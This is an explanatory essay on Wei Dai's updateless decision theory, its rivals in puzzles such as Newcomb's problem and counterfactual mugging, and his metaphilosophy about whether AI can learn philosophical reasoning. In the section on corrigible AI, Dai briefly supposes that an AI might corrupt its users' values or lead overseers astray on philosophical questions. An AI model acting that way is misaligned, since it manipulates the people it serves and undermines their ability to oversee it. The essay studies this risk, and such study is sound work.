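# Wei Dai on metaphilosophy: how humans or AIs could find the correct decision theory

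## Decision theory and the early promise of UDT, 2009 to 2018

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational, given what an agent (a person, or a program that makes choices) believes and wants. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in August 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about human and machine reasoning. For several years UDT seemed to its supporters to solve a whole family of puzzles, the best known of which involves two boxes. Dai later became much less sure of this and moved on to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress.

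### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday a predictor studied you, guessed which you would do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing. The guess is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

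Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. The philosopher James Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes the value of an act A as

U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), summed over K.

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what the agent does. Two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem, one in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty. The agent's choice doesn't cause the box to be full or empty, so the probability that it is full is some fixed number q whatever the agent does.

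- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of q. The predictor's accuracy p never enters the sum.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The sum has the same form, except that the probability of a full box now depends on the act. It is p given that you one-box and 1 − p given that you two-box.

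- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 2p × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, that is, when p exceeds 0.5005. The predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At p = 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

Both arguments are persuasive. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise you to take both boxes, whatever the friend saw. But nearly everyone who wins a million takes only the opaque box.

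EDT has its own awkward case, the smoking lesion. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Smoking is then evidence that you have the lesion, so EDT seems to favour abstaining, even though abstaining would not prevent cancer. Defenders of EDT such as Arif Ahmed and Huw Price reply that a real case of this kind would have to be highly unusual. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) finds this reply convincing.

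### UDT as a rule for choosing policies

Another puzzle, counterfactual mugging, is a problem for both CDT and EDT. Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of decision theory*. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and you have to decide whether to pay.

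An agent that updates on what it has seen gives heads a probability of zero, so paying is simply a loss of $100. CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Such an agent has a motive to rewrite itself ahead of time into one that pays. It therefore lacks reflective consistency, which means that an agent would not choose to replace its own values or decision rule.

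UDT removes the conflict by dropping the update. The agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule from observations to acts, and it judges policies from its prior, the probabilities it held before any observation. The best policy π is the one that maximises

Σ P(w) U(w, π), summed over possible worlds w,

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is how good that world turns out to be if the agent follows π. In counterfactual mugging there are two worlds of equal weight.

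- Pay on tails: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: $0

So the UDT agent hands over the $100, knowing full well that the coin landed tails.

Dai's original post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described the agent as a program, S, with access to its own source code, and gave no formula for policies. The world is a larger program that runs S somewhere inside it. When S chooses an output for a given input, every part of the world that runs S receives that output, and so does any part that runs a different program logically bound to give the same answer. Omega uses such a part to make its prediction. This is logical correlation, a link between two choices that come from the same or similar reasoning, with no causal contact needed. Dai wrote out counterfactual mugging as a few lines of code, with the sides of the coin swapped and a starting balance of $100. Paying gives an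 average final balance of $5,050 and refusing gives $100, which is the same gap of $4,950. Even if Omega predicts imperfectly, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the chance of Omega predicting payment by more than one percentage point.

Dai used an urn of five red and five white balls to show that an agent that never updates can still act as if it learns. The agent watches the balls come out one at a time and must state, before each draw, the probability of red. A logarithmic rule scores its answers. The policy with the best average score is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left, which gives 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Ordinary Bayesian updating produces the same numbers. What the agent does after seeing a red ball doesn't affect its score in worlds where the first ball was white, so it can ignore those worlds. UDT and ordinary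 updating differ only where an act in one situation has consequences in another, as it does when Omega predicts the agent's choices.

In the 2009 version of UDT, the agent picked an output for the one input it had received. Dai revised this in February 2010 so that the agent optimises its whole strategy. McAllister (2011) stated the revised version mathematically in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. The agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs, chooses the best one, and uses it to look up the output when an input arrives.

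In a comment on the 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai recalled why UDT had looked like a clear advance. It seemed to solve several problems at once: Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, cooperation with a twin, and anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning about which observer one is. Dai had first started thinking in the updateless direction because of anthropic reasoning.

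UDT's expected utilities in Newcomb's problem match EDT's, because the predictor's guess depends on the policy. The twin case is a prisoner's dilemma between two clones who each care only about their own sentence. In Schwarz's version, each gets five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. A CDT agent confesses, since confessing saves a year if the twin stays silent and five years if the twin confesses. Two UDT agents running the same program on the same input know that their answers will match, so they can only get one year each or five years each, and they stay silent.

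A standard example of the anthropic kind is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once on heads and twice on tails, and a drug erases her memory of any earlier waking. Some philosophers say that when she wakes she should think the probability of heads is 1/2, and others say 1/3. A UDT agent can act without settling the matter. Suppose that at each waking she may pay x dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin fell tails. If every ticket counts, the policy of buying is worth ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), or 1 − 1.5x, and she should buy at any price below about 67 cents. If the experimenters honour only one ticket per toss, the policy is worth ½ − x and she should stop at 50 cents. The 67-cent limit corresponds to a probability of 1/3 for heads and the 50-cent limit to 1/2, so the two rival answers correspond to two ways of adding up the payoffs.

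UDT also seemed to avoid EDT's trouble with the smoking lesion. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, argued that a UDT agent smokes, because it chooses as if writing its own source code from scratch and so discards any correlation the lesion had already introduced. A commenter who otherwise praised the post thought that redescribing the problem to get the right answer looked like cheating. The complaint has some merit, because much of the work in applying UDT is deciding which parts of the world count as running the agent's program, and the rule for choosing policies gives no method for doing so. Dai had acknowledged this in 2009. His design relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to judge what follows logically from what, and nobody knew how to build one.

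UDT has two close relatives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had been developing timeless decision theory (TDT), which was still unpublished when Dai wrote. Like a UDT agent, a TDT agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that may be running elsewhere, but it chooses an act based on what it currently knows, so it does not pay in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later developed functional decision theory (FDT), which Dai describes as MIRI's variant of UDT.

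### What it would mean for a decision theory to be correct

Yudkowsky and Soares defended FDT mainly by its results, arguing that its followers get the million, serve the short sentence, and rarely attract blackmailers. On this view, the correct theory is the one whose followers fare best. The idea has academic precedents, including David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which Schwarz faulted the two for not mentioning. Schwarz had refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published the objections in 2018.

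In one blackmail case, someone can ruin you by revealing a secret and wants $1, once, to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain never to be in such a position again. An FDT agent refuses because agents who refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz calls this insane, since the threat has already arrived and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He argues that a rational agent asks which of the available acts is best. If the world happens to reward people of another type, rational agents will sometimes end up poorer, but he doesn't think this makes them less rational. Schwarz admits that neither side can settle this clash of judgements from neutral premises.

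Comparing results does not settle the dispute either, because the two sides measure results differently. If two people face the same demand for $1, the one who pays does far better. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a person who sees the million and takes both boxes leaves with $1,001,000, while an FDT agent takes one box and leaves with $1,000,000. FDT agents do better when the comparison covers whole lifetimes and counts how often each type of agent ends up in each situation. Schwarz grants that an engineer designing an agent would care about that. But the best design then depends on the agent's environment, and it would be unwise to build an FDT agent in a world where somebody punishes followers of FDT.

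In 2019, a commenter named artifax argued under Schwarz's post that most of the situations in which FDT agents do worse cannot occur if the predictors are perfect, and that if the predictors are merely good, those situations are rarer than the ones in which FDT agents do better. Artifax added that no theory can protect an agent from someone like the punisher, who penalises it for the theory it started with. Schwarz accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but rejected that average as the test. Schwarz preferred to judge agents by how they do across many decision problems, however those problems arose, but again conceded having no proof that this test was the right one.

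Another of Schwarz's cases is a stronger objection to FDT, because the lifetime measure does not obviously answer it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers even a miserable existence to none. So as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent in his place stays childless and content. The problem arises because FDT agents evaluate an act by asking what would be true if FDT recommended it to everyone, at all times. For every act but one, that supposition is mathematically false, and Yudkowsky and Soares gave no method for working out what would follow from it.

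Schwarz also thinks that we can get the attractive behaviour without a new decision theory, by giving a CDT agent different desires. If each twin minds the other's prison years as much as her own, staying silent is never worse than confessing and is sometimes better. A person proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying is a poor target for blackmail. A CDT agent with these desires still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz doubts that anything much like that problem comes up in practice.

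Part of the quarrel comes from confusing a criterion of rightness, which is a condition an act must meet to be rational, with a decision procedure, which is a method an agent actually runs. Academic philosophers who defend CDT usually mean it as a criterion, so they can consistently refuse to build a machine that runs it. If a predictor is going to inspect the machine tomorrow, building a one-boxer today has the best effects. The two camps therefore often agree on what to build. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* goes further and proposes that the disputed choices are cases of cooperating with one's past self, which would give the same recommendations without a new theory of rational choice.

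The distinction does not resolve the whole disagreement. Many supporters of UDT and FDT also mean their theories as criteria, and they object to CDT because its followers would want to stop following it. They add that a CDT agent would choose an odd replacement, one that cooperates with copies made after the switch and defects against copies made before it, since the decision to switch can causally affect only the later copies. A defender of CDT can accept all this and answer that a true standard of rationality need not be useful to believe.

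Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. The latest PhilPapers survey ran in October and November 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers in its target group completed it. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results in full. On Newcomb's problem, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31 percent towards one, and most of the rest gave some other answer. These figures exclude 714 people who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists who answered were less divided, with 73 percent favouring two boxes and 21 percent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on LessWrong. Most of the people who know the arguments best thus reject one-boxing, the answer UDT was built to deliver, though 48 is a small group. Bourget and Chalmers decline to treat their figures as a guide to which views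 are true, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

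## Dai's account of what philosophy is and why AI may not learn it, 2010 to 2019

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), written a year after he proposed UDT, Dai asked why philosophy makes any progress. He started from the practical aim of building an AI whose goals are good for humanity, which LessWrong writers called "Friendly AI". Dai thought the builders would have to solve either metaphilosophy or most of the open problems in philosophy, and that they had only decades to do it. Metaphilosophy seemed slightly easier to him, or at least fewer people had tried it.

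### Why humans can do philosophy at all

Dai's evidence of progress comes from probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. They learned to analyse gambles by expected value, and later developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and expected utility. The next step was the universal prior, which treats each hypothesis as a computer program and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. By 2010 Dai thought that the universal prior and maximising expected utility with Bayesian updating were both probably wrong or incomplete.

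It is odd that humans can do philosophy. Evolution does not prepare a species for future needs, and it is hard to see how philosophical ability helped foragers or early farmers survive. A mind can also be highly intelligent without this ability. Dai's example is a Bayesian agent that maximises expected utility and starts from the universal prior. That prior gives no weight to a world that no program could simulate, so no evidence could persuade the agent that it lives in one. The agent also could not see that updating on evidence is sometimes a mistake, as supporters of UDT think it is in counterfactual mugging.

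Dai suggested three explanations for the human ability and did not know how to choose between them:

- Almost any mind can do philosophy, and the utility maximiser is a freak.
- Evolution produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else.
- The ability is rare, and humans have it by luck.

A capable AI will probably learn philosophy without special effort if almost any mind can do it, but probably not if humans got the ability by luck.

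The post's other puzzle is why some questions about what one ought to do seem to have objective answers while others may not. If the universal prior is wrong, it seems to be wrong for everyone, and a mind that can't see this is defective. Ethics looks different to Dai, because what people call morality may depend on complicated details of human minds, but he could not explain why the two subjects should differ in this way.

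A commenter pointed out that a question stops counting as philosophy once it has a definite answer. Physics, for example, was once called "natural philosophy". This would make philosophy look less productive than it is, though commenters disagreed about how often fields still split off. One thought arguably none had in the past 150 years. Another named utility theory, subjective probability, and mathematical logic, which had separated by about 1930.

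### What decision theory research is for

By July 2019 Dai was not optimistic that people could solve decision theory definitively. *On the purposes of decision theory research* explains why Dai still found it worth studying. The research could reveal something about the nature of rationality and philosophy, including what people's minds do when they make philosophical progress. It could also show how a flawed decision procedure might cause an AI to fail, help with puzzles such as free will and anthropic reasoning, and improve human reasoning. Dai did not expect it to yield the correct theory to program into an AI, or a proof that some AI has no decision-theoretic flaws.

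Such a proof would need a formal definition of a flaw, which nobody has, and any definition might itself contain a flaw. Researchers can keep searching for mistakes, but they can't show that none remain. So Dai wanted an AI that could find and fix the flaws in its own decision theory. Dai compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for a factoring algorithm is much easier than factoring the number by hand.

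The same worry seems to apply to metaphilosophy, since researchers could not prove an account of philosophy flawless either. Dai guessed that small errors matter less there, because a thinker who starts with roughly sound methods can use them to correct the remaining errors. Dai thought humans plausibly start close enough to a correct metaphilosophy for this to work, whereas their ordinary way of making decisions does not lead to correct decision theory. The evidence that humans start close enough is thin, because nobody has a correct metaphilosophy to compare with ours.

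A commenter complained that the problem was circular, since we need a safe AI to solve decision theory and we need decision theory to build a safe AI. Dai replied that, short of a worldwide agreement not to build such AI, there seemed to be no way to avoid handing some of the difficulty to the AI. Otherwise, he argued, philosophy would fall behind other kinds of progress, with disastrous results.

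Dai thought decision theory was more tractable than most of philosophy because a theory has to solve many problems at once, which makes it easier to tell when someone has made clear progress. But Dai admitted that there had been little clear evidence of progress in recent years.

### White-box and black-box metaphilosophical AI

*Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013) had already described three ways the builders of an AI could handle unsolved philosophical problems. They could solve the problems themselves and code in the answers, which Dai called normative AI. They could understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm, which he called white-box metaphilosophical AI. Or they could build a black-box metaphilosophical AI, which uses the minds of human philosophers to answer philosophical questions without the builders understanding how those minds do it.

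The builders of a normative AI must foresee every philosophical problem it will ever meet. The black-box design is hard to test because people can't easily debug what they don't understand. In some versions, the AI must also become extremely powerful before it can simulate its philosophers, and it might cause a disaster in the meantime. Dai thought the white-box design was perhaps the most promising. So few people had attempted it that there was no strong evidence it was beyond human ability, but there was no visible progress either.

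One commenter defended a black box made of whole brain emulations, working software copies of human brains. Engineers could test the emulations in the ordinary way, and the AI would only have to protect them and carry out their conclusions. Dai found it fairly convincing that cruder AI based on the brain would arrive before faithful emulations, so a project that waited for them would be too late. In 2013, Dai preferred to make humans more intelligent first.

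### Philosophy as a slow but general method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (February 2019), Dai gave a fuller account of what such an algorithm would have to do. Dai described philosophy as what people do with confusing questions, which are those they have no established method for answering. People meet such questions when their circumstances change. For example, they may have firm views about how to treat other humans but no idea whether insects or learning algorithms deserve moral concern.

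Machine learning systems often fail under distributional shift, when inputs differ from their training examples. Dai thought these systems then extrapolate more or less at random, whereas a human can sometimes notice that the case is new, feel confused, and reason about it. One commenter replied that a Bayesian agent does much the same. If a coin lands heads a thousand times and then tails, the agent becomes less certain and starts to explore. But that agent is only moving probability between hypotheses it already had, so it still can't discover that its prior left something out. Dai had made this complaint about utility maximisers in 2010.

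Dai saw no reason to think that philosophy has limits on what it can solve, but he found it painfully slow. A person can spend a lifetime on one problem without gaining much confidence in an answer, and humanity has worked on some problems for thousands of years. He therefore thought the best use of philosophy was to find faster methods. People used it to work out how science should proceed, and scientists then answered questions about nature far more quickly than philosophers could have. Logic did something similar for mathematics, decision theory is an attempt to do it for choices, and metaphilosophy would do it for philosophy itself.

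Some commenters doubted that moving from philosophy to metaphilosophy makes anything easier. One said that we would not expect much from someone who couldn't understand mathematics but proposed to work on metamathematics. Another expected people to solve many particular problems in decision theory, metaphysics and epistemology first, and perhaps notice along the way a few techniques that kept producing the solutions. Those techniques would be the answer to metaphilosophy. The same commenter added that programming a robot to walk is much harder than walking. Dai agreed with much of this, but thought that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one of its members. For example, an AI with a good decision theory could solve a complicated decision problem that its programmers barely understood. Dai also pointed out that humans can already do philosophy, though very slowly.

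### Why nobody knows when a philosophical answer is final

Dai compared mathematics, where a proof settles a question, to the complexity class NP, the set of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A proof may take centuries to find, but checking it is routine, apart from perhaps a few rounds of finding and repairing errors. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough to settle a question.

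A commenter explained the difference between mathematics and philosophy in terms of single steps. Mathematicians agree on a small set of permitted steps, so they can check each line of a proof conclusively. Philosophers have no such set, so somebody may argue against any step they take, and somebody else may then undermine that argument.

Dai found a closer likeness in the general Turing machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer and stops. A general Turing machine may run forever and may go back and change what it has written. If o(t) is its output at time t, the machine solves a problem when there is some time T such that

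o(t) = the correct answer, for every t ≥ T.

The machine gives no signal when it reaches T. Suppose the question is whether some other program ever stops. The machine writes "no", runs the program, and changes its answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its final answer is always right, but while the answer is "no", an observer can't tell whether it will change.

Philosophy seems to Dai to work much the same way, with people changing their minds as they hear new arguments. One commenter gave the example of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, which by the commenter's count stood for 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples. The comparison depends on philosophy eventually converging, and Dai offered no argument for that beyond the progress people have already made.

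Someone whose only way to solve very important problems was a general Turing machine would want to take it apart and copy it, or protect it if that proved impossible. Dai thought protecting human philosophy might mean stopping technological progress, or having an AI take its goals from simulated humans in a safe virtual world.

### What machine learning could copy

The owner could also train a machine learning model to imitate the machine's visible behaviour. Dai saw two problems with this. The machine may have internal states that an observer cannot see. Unless the owner already understands how the machine works, they also have no good way to check that the copy will end up with the same answers.

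To make the difficulty concrete, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts:

- **Propose.** The thinker comes up with new ideas, arguments and counterarguments.
- **Evaluate.** The thinker judges the ideas and arguments already available.
- **Update.** Past ideas and arguments change a hidden state in the thinker, and this changes how the thinker proposes and evaluates from then on.

The search for a decision theory involves all three. Nesov proposed counterfactual mugging, and Dai proposed that agents not update on their observations. Schwarz evaluated FDT and rejected its advice about blackmail. It is harder to see people update their own views. A person who thinks long enough about counterfactual mugging may come to feel that a good theory must be one its followers would never want to abandon. That person will then interpret the blackmail case differently from Schwarz, even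 though both read the same description.

Of the three, evaluation looks easiest for machine learning to capture. Many people can judge the same published argument, and a model can learn to predict their verdicts. Proposals as original as dropping the update are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from. The hidden state is in people's heads, and most of it is never written down.

One plan is therefore to train a model to evaluate arguments and then have a computer search for the arguments it rates highest. Dai thought this had some chance of working well. But the search might find arguments that exploit the model's mistakes, and Dai could not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out the other two parts was safe, especially over the long run. For example, a model trained on the verdicts of academic decision theorists, most of whom favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem,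 would probably give low ratings to arguments for taking only one. Taking both may be right, but if it is wrong, nothing in the system would correct the error.

One commenter suggested building a series of better and better models, and checking them against each other and against human reasoning kept out of their training data. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on answers that most of them found acceptable. Dai thought this much riskier than protecting human philosophers. The models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had tested because nobody yet knew it existed.

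### Five routes to a good outcome

Dai (2019) used these ideas in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* to argue that AI is more dangerous than it would otherwise appear. A good long-term future seems to depend on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Dai at first saw three ways this could happen, all versions of the 2013 designs, and later added two that others had suggested.

1. **Solve the problems first.** Humans answer all the important questions and program the answers into the AI. Philosophers have made slow progress on many of these questions for centuries, and they may overlook some entirely.
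2. **Solve metaphilosophy.** Humans come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI. Nobody has a clear idea how to begin.
3. **Learn from humans.** The AI learns philosophy from people or consults simulations of them. It may copy the wrong things, and its builders would have no good way to tell.
4. **Stop and think.** Everyone agrees to halt technological progress after AI arrives but before humans settle space, and people then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Dai thought it fairly likely that they would need at least a century. The countries and companies involved would have to keep to the agreement throughout.
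5. **Rely on corrigible AI.** A corrigible AI is one that accepts correction from the people it serves. Some of those people care about philosophy, and their AIs keep them safe, and secure them a fair share of resources, until they find the answers. This fails if something corrupts their values first, or if ignorance of philosophy leads to a disaster along the way.

Dai thought any of these routes would be hard to follow without something going wrong. A commenter, Shmi, objected that a list of "only N ways" usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai answered that the list was only what people had come up with so far. He argued that if they keep looking and every plausible approach seems difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is difficult. Shmi accepted this, at least when the people looking have already solved related problems.

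### Whether a corrigible AI could do the philosophy later

Rohin Shah, who was summarizing the post for an AI alignment newsletter, was most hopeful about corrigible AI. He thought it might "just work" if enough of the people overseeing it cared about getting the answers right.

Dai replied that an AI might corrupt its users' values, either by accident or because somebody else wanted it to. Companies compete for customers, so they will tend to build AIs that do what even careless users ask. If the AIs obey the companies instead, the people in charge will hold enormous power, which can corrupt them too. Even a cautious AI that asks its user before acting may change the user's values by asking.

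Shah regarded deliberate corruption mainly as a problem of incentives, and so a matter for policy. He expected careful overseers to worry about accidental corruption, since people already did, and thought a corrigible AI could hold back risky questions until the overseers had worked out which ones were safe. He also did not see why humans had to solve metaphilosophy beforehand. If it was the most promising approach, the overseers could work on it with their AI, whose help should make it easier.

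Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If humans have made little progress on it by the time they build human-level AI, the AI probably won't help much with it, but it will greatly speed up technology.

Shah saw two ways to read this. It might mean that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI to help with, but starting now wouldn't change that, so it is no reason to start. Or it might mean that AI will be unable to help because people did not try earlier, but he saw no argument for that.

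This is a fair criticism of the answer as Dai first put it. Dai's better argument is that philosophy has no equivalent of the experiments that show whether an idea works in science and engineering. Those experiments let people push machine learning hard in these fields without it going far wrong. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a later guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog also treats the lack of such a check as the biggest part of the challenge, but argues that AI may well overcome it. Dai also expected developers to neglect philosophical ability because customers pay more for technical ability.

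Shah said the important question was whether AI would widen the gap between technology and philosophy faster than the gap would grow without it. He suspected that it might not, because experiments are slow and give little data, while much philosophical writing is already online. He also expected developers to produce AI by a process somewhat like the one that produced humans, which would give it a similar mix of abilities. He added that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement there. He described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

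Dai agreed that AI might turn out like humans in this respect. Nobody knows why humans developed philosophical ability, so nobody can rule out that AI will develop it for the same reason. But Dai thought it was risky to rely on this. He asked how people who didn't understand philosophy would know that an AI that seemed to be helping with it wasn't leading them astray. Shah called the risk a strong argument for Dai's position. Shah remained optimistic, but took the optimism out of his newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

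### How much philosophy a good future needs

Another commenter, William_S, questioned whether the future depends on full solutions, suggesting that it might be fairly easy to do philosophy well enough for a "pretty good future" and very hard or impossible to do it well enough for the best one. Dai's argument seemed to assume that even the first is hard.

Dai granted a significant chance that it isn't. Dai had written elsewhere about the possibility of influencing universes larger or richer than ours, where far more might be at stake. If such influence turns out to be impossible or not worth pursuing, people will lose nothing by never understanding it. But Dai did not want to rely on luck to reduce the risk of catastrophe. William_S accepted the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because humanity might otherwise lose a great deal of value, but did not accept that a good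 future requires enormous philosophical progress. Dai replied that even a modest goal leaves the problem of AI corrupting people's values, and that there were few ways to deal with that problem besides making much more philosophical progress.

Shmi suspected that work on AI could succeed without full solutions, as physics had. Soviet physicists rejected a family of theories for years over an apparent inconsistency called the Landau pole. Other physicists found a way to calculate anyway, and quantum electrodynamics became the most precise theory in physics, though Shmi said it is still mathematically inconsistent. But philosophers have no equivalent of the experiments that showed physicists their theory was good enough.

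Dai did not expect anyone to solve metaphilosophy before someone built human-level AI, but saw trying as a small chance of a very large benefit. Dai also thought that someone had to try, if only to gather evidence that the problem is hard. Without that evidence, there might be no way to persuade people to accept a sacrifice as great as stopping technological progress. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a June 2026 interview with Dai, still began with whether we must solve metaphilosophy before trusting AI with philosophical questions.

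## The problems that UDT left open: Dai's post of September 2023 and the replies

Dai published *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* on 13 September 2023. By then Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. MIRI had presented FDT as a clear advance. Dai suggested that academic philosophers might have taken more interest if MIRI had instead said that this line of thinking makes decision theory more puzzling than anyone had realised. Dai soon called this criticism probably unfair, having apparently not raised it when MIRI sent drafts of its paper for review. The post lists seven problems. As far as Dai knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them, and most were "wide open".

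### Copies and the meaning of "me"

Indexical values, such as wanting a good outcome for this copy of oneself, refer to "me", "here" or "now". They lack reflective consistency. Suppose a machine will copy you tonight, and tomorrow a coin toss will pick one of the two resulting people, who may give up $10 so that the other receives $100. Tonight you could turn out to be either person, so you want whoever the coin picks to give up the $10. Tomorrow that person, caring only about "me", will refuse. You therefore have a reason to change your values before the copying.

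UDT avoids the conflict by assuming that the agent has no indexical values. Its utility function scores whole worlds. It may give one copy more weight than another, but the weights can't change when the agent learns which copy it is. Humans do seem to have indexical values, and Dai did not know what they should do about them. A commenter suggested that anyone unsure whether they are the original or the copy should serve the original's interests. Another doubted that there is always an original.

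Dai was also unsure about UDT's treatment of anthropic reasoning. In Sleeping Beauty, the price Beauty should pay for a ticket depended on how the experimenters counted tickets. When no experimenter sets a counting rule, the price can depend on what the agent values. Suppose one person is created if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, and each can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. A UDT agent that cares about everyone's total winnings will pay up to 67 cents, and one that cares about their average winnings will pay up to 50 cents.

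Dai knew of no good reason to think this was wrong, but did not think it settled the problem. Somebody still has to show which preferences are right, or that none are. Dai noted that people "don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems". One commenter saw no philosophical difficulty if no logical law fixes our preferences about copies. If the commenter is right, the problem is already solved, but the commenter gave no argument that would persuade someone who suspects there is a right answer.

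### What would follow from a different choice

A UDT agent compares policies by supposing that it adopts each one and working out how the world would go. Schwarz's objection to FDT applies here too, since all but one of these suppositions are mathematically false.

One version of UDT uses logical conditionals. The agent treats its output as a mathematical fact it doesn't yet know, and asks how likely other facts are given each possible output. Another version uses logical counterfactuals, which describe what else would change if the output were different while unrelated mathematics stayed the same. *Understanding updatelessness in the context of EDT and CDT* calls the first version UEDT and the second UCDT.

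The old dispute between EDT and CDT thus returns inside UDT. With conditionals, an agent might refuse a good option because choosing it would be bad news about some theorem its choice doesn't affect, much as EDT seems to favour abstaining from smoking. Counterfactuals require a rule for which mathematics counts as unrelated, and there is no agreed rule. Ordinary if-then logic also fails. Suppose an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has proved that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then true in ordinary logic because its first half is false, and an agent that relies on such statements takes the $5.

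Humans have a further difficulty because they can't read their own minds the way some programs can read their own source code. For such a program, like the agent in Dai's 2009 post, whether another program will give the same answer is a well-defined mathematical question, even if a hard one. A commenter replied that people manage to reason about each other's choices anyway, for example when they urge each other to vote because democracy would fail if nobody did. But this kind of reasoning doesn't show how strongly two people's decisions are correlated, and the right choice can depend on that.

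Suppose that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. (The numbers are illustrative, since Dai's post gives none.) Suppose also that the other player makes the same choice as you with probability r, whichever choice you make.

- Cooperate: 3r
- Defect: r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better when r exceeds 5/7, or about 71 percent. For two copies of one program, r is well above that threshold, but nobody knows how to calculate it for two strangers. Dai guesses that there is very little logical correlation between humans, in which case people following UDT would act much as they would under CDT.

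Dai listed the difficulty of game theory as a separate problem. A CDT agent can treat the other player's strategy as fixed and look for the best response to it, but a UDT agent has to consider that the other player's strategy may change with its own. How much it changes depends on how the other player reasons about the UDT agent.

### Committing before you think

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel will win, as long as the other driver hasn't already done the same. This creates a commitment race, in which each driver has a reason to commit first, and they crash if both commit.

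Agents that can predict each other may race to commit first, even with no difference in clock time. An agent that works out what its opponent will do may end up giving way, while one that commits before working this out cannot be pressured into it. The race depends on the order in which the agents reason, which LessWrong writers call logical time, and the agent that commits earliest has thought least.

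The obvious remedy is logical updatelessness, in which a UDT agent ignores its mathematical discoveries as well as its observations. It would then pay in a counterfactual mugging that used the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin, even after calculating the digit. But it has to base its choice on some earlier state of knowledge, and an agent that has barely thought about a problem may have absurd beliefs about it.

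Martín Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, drew on months of work with Abram Demski on formalising this idea. Soto concluded that an agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its opponents, but they can exploit that dependence. A commenter illustrated this trade-off with Chicken. A driver who swerves for anyone who always goes straight gives rivals a reason to always go straight, but two drivers who always go straight will crash. Soto argued that no rule tells every agent when to let its actions depend on new information, because the answer depends on the agent's prior. Agents with different priors may therefore commit to policies that clash.

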